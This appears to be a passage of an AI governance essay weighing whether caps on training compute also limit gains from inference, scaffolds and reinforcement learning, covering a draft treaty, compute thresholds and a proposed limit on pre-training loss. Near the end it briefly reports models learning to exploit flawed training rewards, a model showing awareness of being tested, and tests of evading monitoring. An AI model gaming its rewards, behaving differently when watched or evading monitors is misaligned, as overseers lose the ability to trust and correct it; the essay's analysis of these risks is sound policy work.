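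The rate also depends on how the developer divides the training compute between parameters and text. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, gave every model the same inference budget, so that smaller models got more attempts. A budget that pays for one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model pays for 70 passes through a 1-billion-parameter one. They fitted two formulas to 106 small models, and both recommended a much smaller model trained on much more text than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. One of the formulas adds a term for the number of attempts, *n*, to the earlier formula for pre-training loss:

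L = a/N^α + b/D^β + e + c/n^γ,

where *L* is now the loss on a task, and *c* and γ are further constants. The last term does not depend on the model's parameters or training text, so the formula assumes that extra attempts reduce the loss equally at every scale. It can't show whether large models gain more from them. All 106 models had fewer than a billion parameters, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the *n* answers was right, which in practice requires a perfect checker.

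### An estimate from recent models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looks for the same exchange in current models. It combines test results from the firm Artificial Analysis with training compute estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. It then groups the results by training compute and by tokens used, and averages the ten best scores in each group.

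To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the test, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order of magnitude less training, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both estimates agree with Villalobos and Atkinson's rule.

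Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, because each token takes less compute on a smaller model. If the models with a tenth of the training compute had about a third as many active parameters, 14 times the tokens would take only 4 to 5 times the inference compute. On that assumption, replacing training compute takes less inference compute than either figure suggests.

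The scores formed rough L-shapes on the other tests too, and models with more training compute generally scored higher at any given number of tokens. Among the models released in each half-year, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens. But each curve connects different models instead of tracking one model as its tokens increased, and some models at the high-token end may just have been verbose.

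### Where larger token budgets stop helping

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran that experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same simple scaffold and up to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the record of earlier work grew too long, the model summarised it and continued. The model could submit any number of answers, and in half of the runs they told it whether each one was right.

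The table compares evaluators' typical budgets with the largest budgets in the study. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
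| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. Going from the typical budget to the largest one added few points only because the two budgets are close. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the typical budget. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from two sets of hacking tasks. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on one set, and three of five were still improving at 100 million on the other, which is a single long simulated attack.

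Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The scoring was generous, since a run counted as a success if any submission was right, even when the model couldn't identify which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most tests. The curves therefore show how well models can do with extra tokens and a good checker. A more elaborate scaffold might have moved the plateaus, so they don't establish a limit on what inference can add.

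The gain from extra thinking also depends on the kind of task within a single test. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes several kinds of thinking, measured the gain in log-odds from each step up in thinking effort. Going from medium to high effort added 0.26 on logical reasoning, which multiplies the odds of success by roughly 1.3, but only about 0.12 on world knowledge, a factor of roughly 1.13. For GPT 5.4 Pro, going from high to the highest setting added 0.012 overall, well within the margin of error.

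### Newer models are not just larger ones

In McFadyen and colleagues' study, newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors. On the six tests that allowed the comparison, newer models could solve more tasks, and on all but HealthBench they solved them more reliably. They used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six.

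Splitting the largest token budget into ten separate attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five main tests. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with the split budget than with one long attempt. Progress between releases seems to have increased the gains from long runs and reduced the gains from repeated attempts.

None of this shows what training compute contributed, because the study orders models by release date, and newer models can do much better than older ones without more training compute. Epoch AI's benchmark data show newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beating older ones trained with the same compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, the ten months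 between the oldest and newest of the six models would be equivalent to a 10- to 30-fold increase in training compute, even if the developers had used no more of it. Enhancements also improve with time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that enhancements and other post-training methods add a factor of about 3 a year.

The same problem affects the exchange rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude. If the models with less training compute were also newer, some of the gain that the comparison attributes to extra tokens came from better training, and replacing training compute takes more inference compute than the estimate suggests. If those models were older, it takes less inference compute than estimated.

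Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two OpenAI models avoids this difficulty. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much training compute. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score also rose 5.15 times as fast as the smaller model's when both used more tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model's score rose faster. Training compute and inference were therefore complements on SciCode and substitutes on tau2-bench. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests, which is consistent with the gain peaking at a higher capability on harder tasks.

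These ratios are fragile because each slope comes from just two points, low and high reasoning effort, according to the post's appendix. The slopes measure the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, although the text describes them as the gain per token. A ratio of 5.15 can also arise because the smaller model hardly improved, and it doesn't show how many points the larger one gained. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference substitutes for training compute most effectively on harder, longer tasks. The slopes suggest the opposite, because a model with less training compute can't catch up by using more tokens on tasks where the same increase helps the larger model more.

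## Does a cap on training compute also cap what enhancements can add?

Extra inference can make up for less training compute only up to a point. A rule that limits training might therefore also limit what people can achieve with scaffolds and long reasoning, even if it doesn't mention them. This matters a great deal for a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival.

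### A draft treaty that limits training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. The draft agreement defines this as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It sorts training runs by the compute they use.

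| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Declaration in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Post-training here means training after a model's initial large-scale training, including any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same figures.

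The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by current standards. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a training run of that size costs around a million dollars, and two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, took about four and five times as much compute, respectively. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can know what a model can do until it has been trained, whereas developers can estimate the compute beforehand.

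The cap does not cover work that leaves a model's weights frozen. Under the draft, a process is training only if it optimises the model's parameters, and the draft's list of methods for creating frontier models explicitly excludes prompting. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote other models' scaffolds in *HarnessX* without changing any parameters, so that work would not count as training under the draft, however much compute it used.

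People could also keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP of post-training on these models, or 1% of the training compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP model. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning for enhancements usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, so much of it would remain legal.

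Some other provisions do apply to enhancements. The treaty's technical body would watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better, and it could tighten the thresholds in response. The draft also restricts research. Its software examples are all about training methods, but according to the commentary, the ban would also have to cover better inference algorithms.

Inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, mainly to check that nobody is using it for prohibited training. Ordinary inference would remain legal, and smaller clusters could run it without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. Since gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, that would be enough for about a trillion tokens. Real systems generate text far more slowly, but even at 1% of that rate, the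 chips could complete about 100 runs a week of 100 million tokens each, the largest budget in the results that McFadyen and colleagues reported. The treaty would therefore limit enhancements mainly by limiting which models people have to enhance.

### Most laws use compute to trigger duties

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, not to cap training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which gives its developer additional obligations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the US government has since revoked it. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP together with a revenue threshold to decide which firms have transparency duties. Britain has no binding threshold, according to *Beyond Training*, which lists the EU, US and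 British rules as of September 2026.

That paper says none of the three addresses inference. This is true of the thresholds themselves, but the EU has other ways to take inference into account. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) points out that the Act's code of practice requires developers of the most advanced models to consider inference compute. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if training it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

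If enhancements lift a model above the level a threshold was meant to catch, a regulator with the power to add duties can still do so afterwards. A cap leaves less room for error because it is meant to prevent anyone from having a dangerous model, and a model that becomes dangerous with a new scaffold might already be on thousands of computers.

### The argument that a cap limits enhancements too

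Let S(C) be the best score that anyone can get from a model trained with C FLOP, using whatever enhancement works best:

S(C) = the maximum of P(C, E) over all available enhancements E.

Let T be the level of concern, meaning the score on some set of dangerous tasks that the treaty is supposed to keep out of reach. The argument then has four steps:

1. The cap keeps training compute at or below some amount C_cap.
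2. With the same training methods, less compute produces a less capable model.
3. A less capable model has a lower best score, however much inference or scaffolding people add.
4. No one can therefore score higher than S(C_cap), and the cap is sufficient if S(C_cap) is below T.

The first step doesn't hold for models that already exist, and the second depends on training methods staying the same. The experiments on small models give some support to the third. Repeated sampling doesn't help a model whose chance of success is zero, and a model that makes an error in one step out of twenty will usually fail a long task. But these results show only that a weaker model tends to have a lower best score, not whether that score is low enough.

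The argument also doesn't depend on whether scale and enhancements are complements or substitutes, because what matters to a regulator is the capped model's final score. Suppose the level of concern is 60%. If an enhancement raises a capped model from 20% to 50% and a larger model from 70% to 80%, scale and the enhancement are substitutes in points, and the cap works because the capped model stays below 60%. If the enhancement instead raises the capped model from 20% to 65% and the larger one from 40% to 95%, they are complements, and the cap fails.

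### Three ways a capped model could respond to more inference

The invented scores below are for three capped models that each start at 10% on a set of dangerous tasks. The level of concern is a score of 50%.

| Inference compute | Levels off below 50% | Levels off above 50% | No visible plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 times | 20% | 35% | 22% |
| 100 times | 28% | 55% | 34% |
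| 1,000 times | 30% | 60% | 46% |
| 10,000 times | 30% | 60% | 58% |

If the score levels off below 50%, the cap on training compute is enough without controls on inference. If it levels off above 50%, the cap only makes the dangerous capability more expensive to reach, and regulators must lower the cap or control inference as well. If there is no visible plateau, the limit is how much inference people can afford. An evaluator who stopped at 100 times the normal budget would measure scores of 28% and 34% for the models that eventually reach 30% and 58%, and might well judge both to be safe.

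Performance is most likely to keep improving without a plateau on tasks whose results are easy to check. If a capped model finds a working attack on a piece of software once in 10,000 attempts, 30,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The attacker can recognise a working attack by trying each one on their own copy of the software. McFadyen and colleagues found no plateau on some hacking tasks even at 50 or 100 million tokens. A cap still helps by making each attempt less likely to succeed. If the chance were one in a billion, the attacker would need three billion attempts for the same 95% chance.

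Cheaper inference weakens that protection. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index has been falling about 73-fold a year, but part of that drop comes from better models and chips, which the draft treaty would also restrict.

Scher and colleagues accept that a cap would not be enough if existing models could cause catastrophic harm through inference. Governments would then have to control inference too, which they expect to be more invasive and perhaps impossible to verify. They thought the models available in August 2025 did not obviously pose this problem, but much stronger models have appeared since.

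*Beyond Training* reviews 20 ways of governing inference, such as monitoring use and verifying which model a provider is running. For 15 of them, the basic technology is already in commercial use. However, the paper rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and a treaty between the United States and China would most need to monitor states of that kind.

### How far can extra inference carry a capped model?

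Ord first argued that inference could undermine compute thresholds in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The essay gives a rule of thumb for the training compute that a model with extra inference appears to have:

log₁₀(effective training compute) = log₁₀(C) + 0.7 × log₁₀(m),

where *m* is the factor by which inference compute has grown. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the inference, this comes to 24 + 2.8 = 26.8. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times above MIRI's cap. Few people could afford that much inference on every task, but Ord notes that someone might use it for a small number of important ones.

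Ruiloba Portilla considers this worry overstated, because scores levelled off in the data and models with more training compute did better at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla and Ord nearly agree on the exchange rate between inference and training, since Ruiloba Portilla's reported estimate also gives a factor of about 0.7 in Ord's formula. They disagree about how long the exchange continues before scores level off. Ord's example requires it to hold over a 10,000-fold increase in inference and to replace a thousandfold difference in training. Villalobos and Atkinson thought a trade of this size was about the most that combined techniques could achieve, except on tasks with a reliable checker.

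Neither side has good evidence on that range. Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini without reaching a plateau, but these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show one model improving over the whole range. Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus have the same weakness, and they leave out repeated sampling. The third step of the argument for a cap depends on how training compute affects the point where more tokens stop helping, which the post acknowledges remains unclear.

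In a February 2025 essay, Ord warned that inference scaling could "derail" governance by compute thresholds. By October, Ord had softened this position, writing that inference scaling complicates the thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean abandoning them, since larger models also benefit from inference and the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training compute. One possible fix is to add a second, lower threshold for models trained to make good use of long inference, for example 10²⁴ FLOP alongside a main threshold of 10²⁶.

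Another fix would be to count inference compute toward the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of performance, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether to do so. But, as Forethought's essay points out, the same weights would then fall above or below the threshold depending on how someone used them. An inspector can check a model's training compute, but not how much inference compute its future users will use.

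*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, ICML 2026) argues that developers can already reach frontier capabilities by combining training runs below a threshold with extra inference. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well under the EU's threshold but above MIRI's cap, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This shows that a model below the EU's threshold can be very capable, but not how much of its capability came from inference. R1 also had reasoning training, which changed its weights, and it came out after o1, so better training methods may account for part of the result.

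The paper's proposed reforms would also be useful under a cap. Developers would declare the largest inference budget users can select, and evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at that budget and at smaller ones. For open-weight models, though, the declared budget wouldn't limit users, who can run the models for as long as they like.

### Better scaffolds may need better models

Goemans and colleagues expect simple scaffolds, such as standard tools and prompts, to add less as models improve, while complex systems with many steps and tools may add more when the underlying model is very capable. They give examples of both kinds but do not measure either trend. The controlled studies of scaffolds partly support these expectations. Hu and colleagues found that the richer scaffold helped the newest models most on open-ended programming, while in *HarnessX* a weak model gained most on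 several tests.

If enhancements add more to larger models, a cap on training compute would also limit what enhancements can add. A model held below the capability that complex scaffolds require would miss the gains from those scaffolds as well as the gains from extra training. The cap would not have this effect on stronger models that already exist, and a new scaffold might add the most to those. Scaffolds also spread easily, because once people know how to build one, they can use it with every suitable model for far less than it costs to train a new model.

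Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that base models still limit what enhancements can do. They concede that many of the best-known successes used models at or near the frontier, including Big Sleep, a Google system that found a previously unknown software vulnerability. They reply that dangerous capabilities can spread to more people even if the best systems remain at the frontier, because cheaper models keep improving. A cap would weaken that reply by slowing the improvement of new models. It would do less to limit another source of gains they describe, access to restricted assets such as classified data on software flaws. Governments hold most of these assets, so the states that sign a treaty could have better enhancements than any outside evaluator can test.

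### A safety margin for enhancements

Regulators could allow for enhancements by setting the cap below the level that would be safe without them. If a bare model reaches the level of concern at C_T FLOP, and enhancements are worth *k* times the training compute, the cap has to satisfy

C_cap × k ≤ C_T.

Suppose the level of concern is 10²⁶ FLOP without enhancements.

| Compute-equivalent gain *k* | Highest cap that keeps enhanced models at or below the level of concern |
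|---|---|
| 5 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 20 | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 10²⁴ FLOP |

On these assumptions, MIRI's cap would leave room for a hundredfold gain. By Ord's rule of thumb, about 700 times the normal amount of inference would produce that gain on its own, if scores had not levelled off by then. MIRI chose a deliberately cautious figure rather than deriving its cap this way. It states that nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model needs, and it lists the effects of inference and post-training among the uncertainties.

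The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *k*, which can change with scale. Suppose that *k* is 5 for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP but 20 for one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, because the larger model can use more complex scaffolds. With enhancements, the smaller model performs like a bare model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the level of concern. The larger one performs like a bare model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is four times that level. A regulator who measured *k* only on the smaller model would set the cap at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and allow the larger one. Measuring *k* only on frontier models can cause the same mistake if *k* is higher for smaller models.

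The margin would also shrink as people found better enhancements. If *k* started at 5 and doubled every year, it would reach 20 after two years, and the safe cap would fall from 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lowering the cap then would limit new training runs but would not remove existing models. The margin does not cover models trained before the treaty either. If one of them was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fivefold gain would put it above the level of concern, whatever the cap on new models.

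To set the margin, researchers would need to measure *k* on dangerous tasks, using models trained near the proposed cap and the best available scaffolds. They would have to raise the inference budget until the score levelled off or the cost exceeded what a determined government or criminal group could pay. The cap should then be based on the largest *k* on any task of concern, because an average could hide a very large gain on hacking among small gains elsewhere. The level of concern must also use the same baseline as *k*. Many agent tasks are impossible without some scaffold, so C_T would usually refer to a model in a standard scaffold, and *k* should count only what better enhancements add to that. Otherwise the margin would count the standard scaffold's contribution twice.

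Two models that anyone can download lie on either side of MIRI's cap. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP for gpt-oss-20b and about 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b. If gpt-oss-20b with the best enhancements matched gpt-oss-120b in a standard scaffold on dangerous tasks, *k* would be about 9 at that scale. If its performance then levelled off, a hundredfold margin would look generous for today's enhancements. If it kept improving, the comparison would give only a lower bound on the margin a cap needs.

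## Does the cap still bind when the same compute trains better models?

The case for a cap assumes that less training compute means a less capable model. That holds only while training methods stay the same, and they have been improving quickly. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outsiders had usually guessed higher figures. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that achieve the same capability with less compute.

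机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute would still matter a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A cap on single runs doesn't restrict most of that compute unless it comes with limits on research like those in MIRI's draft.

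The largest Claude models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, in a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), pointed out that they may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guessed that using the methods of 2026 is about as useful as tripling the compute, and that a developer using them would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Claude Fable 5. That would be a hundred times MIRI's cap, but the estimate rests on guesses about models whose size Anthropic has not published.

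### What a capped run gains each year

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *a* every year. After *t* years, a training run at the cap produces a model as good as the original methods would have produced with

C_eff = C_cap × aᵗ.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that *a* is about 6. The table uses this value for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The scores are invented, based on the assumption that each year of progress triples the odds of success and a scaffold triples them again.

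| Years under the cap | Equivalent compute with the original methods | Without scaffold | With scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 4% | 10% | 6 |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 50% | 75% | 25 |

Training compute is the same in every row, but the gain from the scaffold roughly quadruples because better training moves the model from the range where scaffolds add little to the range where they add most. The increase would be larger if the first model could not follow the scaffold at all.

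Something like this may already have happened on SWE-bench Verified. The newer Qwen3.5-9B has less than a third as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but it started with a higher score and gained about four times as many points from improved scaffolds. The comparison is rough because the two results come from studies with different scaffolds and scoring rules.

Progress in training also uses up the safety margin that regulators might leave for enhancements. The condition for a safe cap becomes

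C_cap × aᵗ × k ≤ C_T,

where *k* is again the compute-equivalent gain and C_T the compute at which a bare model, trained with the original methods, reaches the level of concern. At sixfold progress a year, the hundredfold margin of the earlier example (a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and a C_T of 10²⁶) would last about 31 months with no enhancements and about 15 months with enhancements worth a factor of ten. At 16-fold, the low end of MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress, it would last about 20 months and 10 months. These periods may be too short, because an estimate of *a* from benchmark scores can already include gains from reasoning training and longer thinking, which *k* would then count again.

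Regulators could lower the cap to keep pace, but inspectors would then have to watch far smaller clusters of chips. Dividing 10²⁴ FLOP by six every year gives about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP after three years, below the level at which MIRI's draft requires any approval or monitoring.

### Why progress could be slower under a cap

The sixfold figure may not apply to small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that some efficiency gains appear only at large scale. Suppose two years of research cut the compute needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run by a factor of 36, but the saving halves with every tenfold drop in compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP the saving is only ninefold, so a run capped there would be equivalent to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10²⁵.

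A cap would also keep researchers from discovering methods that work only at scales they can't reach. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes this point about companies that automate their research while their compute stays fixed. If progress has depended on such methods, it could become much slower once training runs stop growing. Davidson also gives some evidence against such a slowdown, which is that METR, which evaluates frontier models, foresaw no bottlenecks.

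Some apparent improvements in training small models depend on larger models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Most rules count only the compute used to train the student. Under a cap, developers could not train new teachers above the limit, so this source of progress would eventually weaken. But they could keep distilling from existing models above the limit for years.

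Reasoning training may also depend on scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. But reasoning training works well only on a strong pre-trained model. If capped models are too weak to benefit fully, the recent pace of progress is a poor guide to how much they would gain.

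### When enhanced outputs become training data

Developers can also use extra inference to improve a model's weights. Ord's essay for Forethought describes this as another way around a compute threshold, besides using more inference on a finished model. A developer runs a model with many attempts, long reasoning or a scaffold, then trains the model on the best outputs. The new model can do in one attempt some of what used to take many, and the developer can repeat the process with it.

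Each round of training on an enhanced model's outputs turns part of the enhancement's gain into baseline capability. In the invented table, a model at 25% reaches 50% with a scaffold. If training on those outputs brought the bare model to 50%, and the scaffold still tripled the odds, the scaffold would take it to 75%. That one round would match a year of algorithmic progress. In practice, a round will usually transfer less than the full gain, and it needs a good checker because the next model also learns from any wrong solutions that pass.

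A limit on post-training compute applies directly to this loop, but how much it restricts the loop depends on what inspectors count. For example, suppose a model that uses 5 billion parameters per token writes 100 solutions, of 10,000 tokens each, to each of a million problems, and the developer then trains it on one correct solution per problem.

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 10¹² | 10²² |
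| Training on the chosen ones | 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Writing the solutions takes about 33 times as much compute as training on them. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training would allow more than 300 such rounds if only the training counts, and fewer than ten if the writing counts too. Under the draft's definition of training, writing alone would probably not count. Epoch AI notes that the EU AI Act counts generating synthetic data toward training compute, while President Biden's executive order did not.

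The limit would matter more for large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model to reason by reinforcement learning alone, which raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 10% to 71%. According to Epoch AI, that training took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. For a base model at MIRI's cap, a fifth would be 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the limit. But if the efficiency of reinforcement learning also grew sixfold a year, the same training would fit under the limit within five months.

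### A limit on loss instead of compute

Since better methods weaken a cap on compute, a regulator could try to limit a result of training instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes pre-training loss as a shared measure. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and published the company's own figures to start the discussion. For a text of *n* tokens, the loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is

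L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of about 50%, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms as this formula does. The measure falls when a model predicts better, whether the developer used more compute or better methods, so algorithmic progress cannot erode a limit on loss in the way that it erodes a limit on FLOP.

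OpenAI's strongest unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. Developers would agree not to cross certain limits until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of checking a model's chain-of-thought.

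*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the losses of 13 models on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the faster rate, OpenAI would go from a loss of 0.732 to Pachocki's range in roughly two and a half to four months. At the slower rate, it would take about one and a half years to reach the top of the range.

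The cause of the change is unclear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and was catching up, which would make the fast rate temporary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of text.

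The capability indexes show no matching acceleration, which is the more informative finding for enhancements. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible reason from a December METR note. Models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that skill can raise test scores while loss barely moves. This also fits Mowshowitz's observation that OpenAI's pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the progress in between came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. If the hypothesis is right, a limit on loss would leave developers free to increase what models gain from long reasoning.

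### Models with the same loss can differ widely

Kaplan objects to a limit on loss mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the evidence, with capability measured on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each company measures loss on its own data, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
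|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A regulator needs an upper bound on capability, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set only a lower bound.

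The gap between GPT-4o and o1 comes partly from written reasoning, since o1 thinks at length before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This suggests that a limit on loss could miss both the change in the weights and the longer thinking that the change makes useful.

Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate falls near the end of training or by training partly for something other than predicting the next token. Customers do not buy a model for its loss, so a worse figure would not hurt sales, whereas a deliberately worse score on a capability index usually means a worse product. Even honest developers would need to agree on units. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points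 out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. A model with a loss of 0.6 and 1.5 tokens per word predicts text exactly as well as one with a loss of 0.75 and 1.2 tokens per word. The difference in units, at least, is easy to correct by measuring loss per word or per character.

Kaplan is also concerned that, if pre-training were limited, developers would probably apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. This can teach a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewards it. In an automated audit of four Claude models given the same later training, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested.

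However, holding loss constant could keep models dependent on reasoning that people can inspect, even while reinforcement learning made that reasoning more effective. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. In the terms of the earlier forced-answer experiments, direct accuracy rises, so written reasoning adds less on short problems, and a monitor has less text to read. Kaplan accepts that less inspectable reasoning is a real risk of stronger pre-training, but thinks that unlimited reinforcement learning on limited base models would be worse.

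Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The index would reflect gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, but it would reflect gains from scaffolds only to the extent that evaluators used good ones. A score could go out of date as soon as someone built a better scaffold for the same weights. The index scores above already have a version of this problem, because Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the public one.

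### Existing base models may already be enough

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version of the idea, in which developers would train no model with a lower loss than today's for at least a few months. They support this but think other ways of slowing AI would work better. One reason is that existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit. They call this plausible but don't measure how far post-training can improve a fixed base model.

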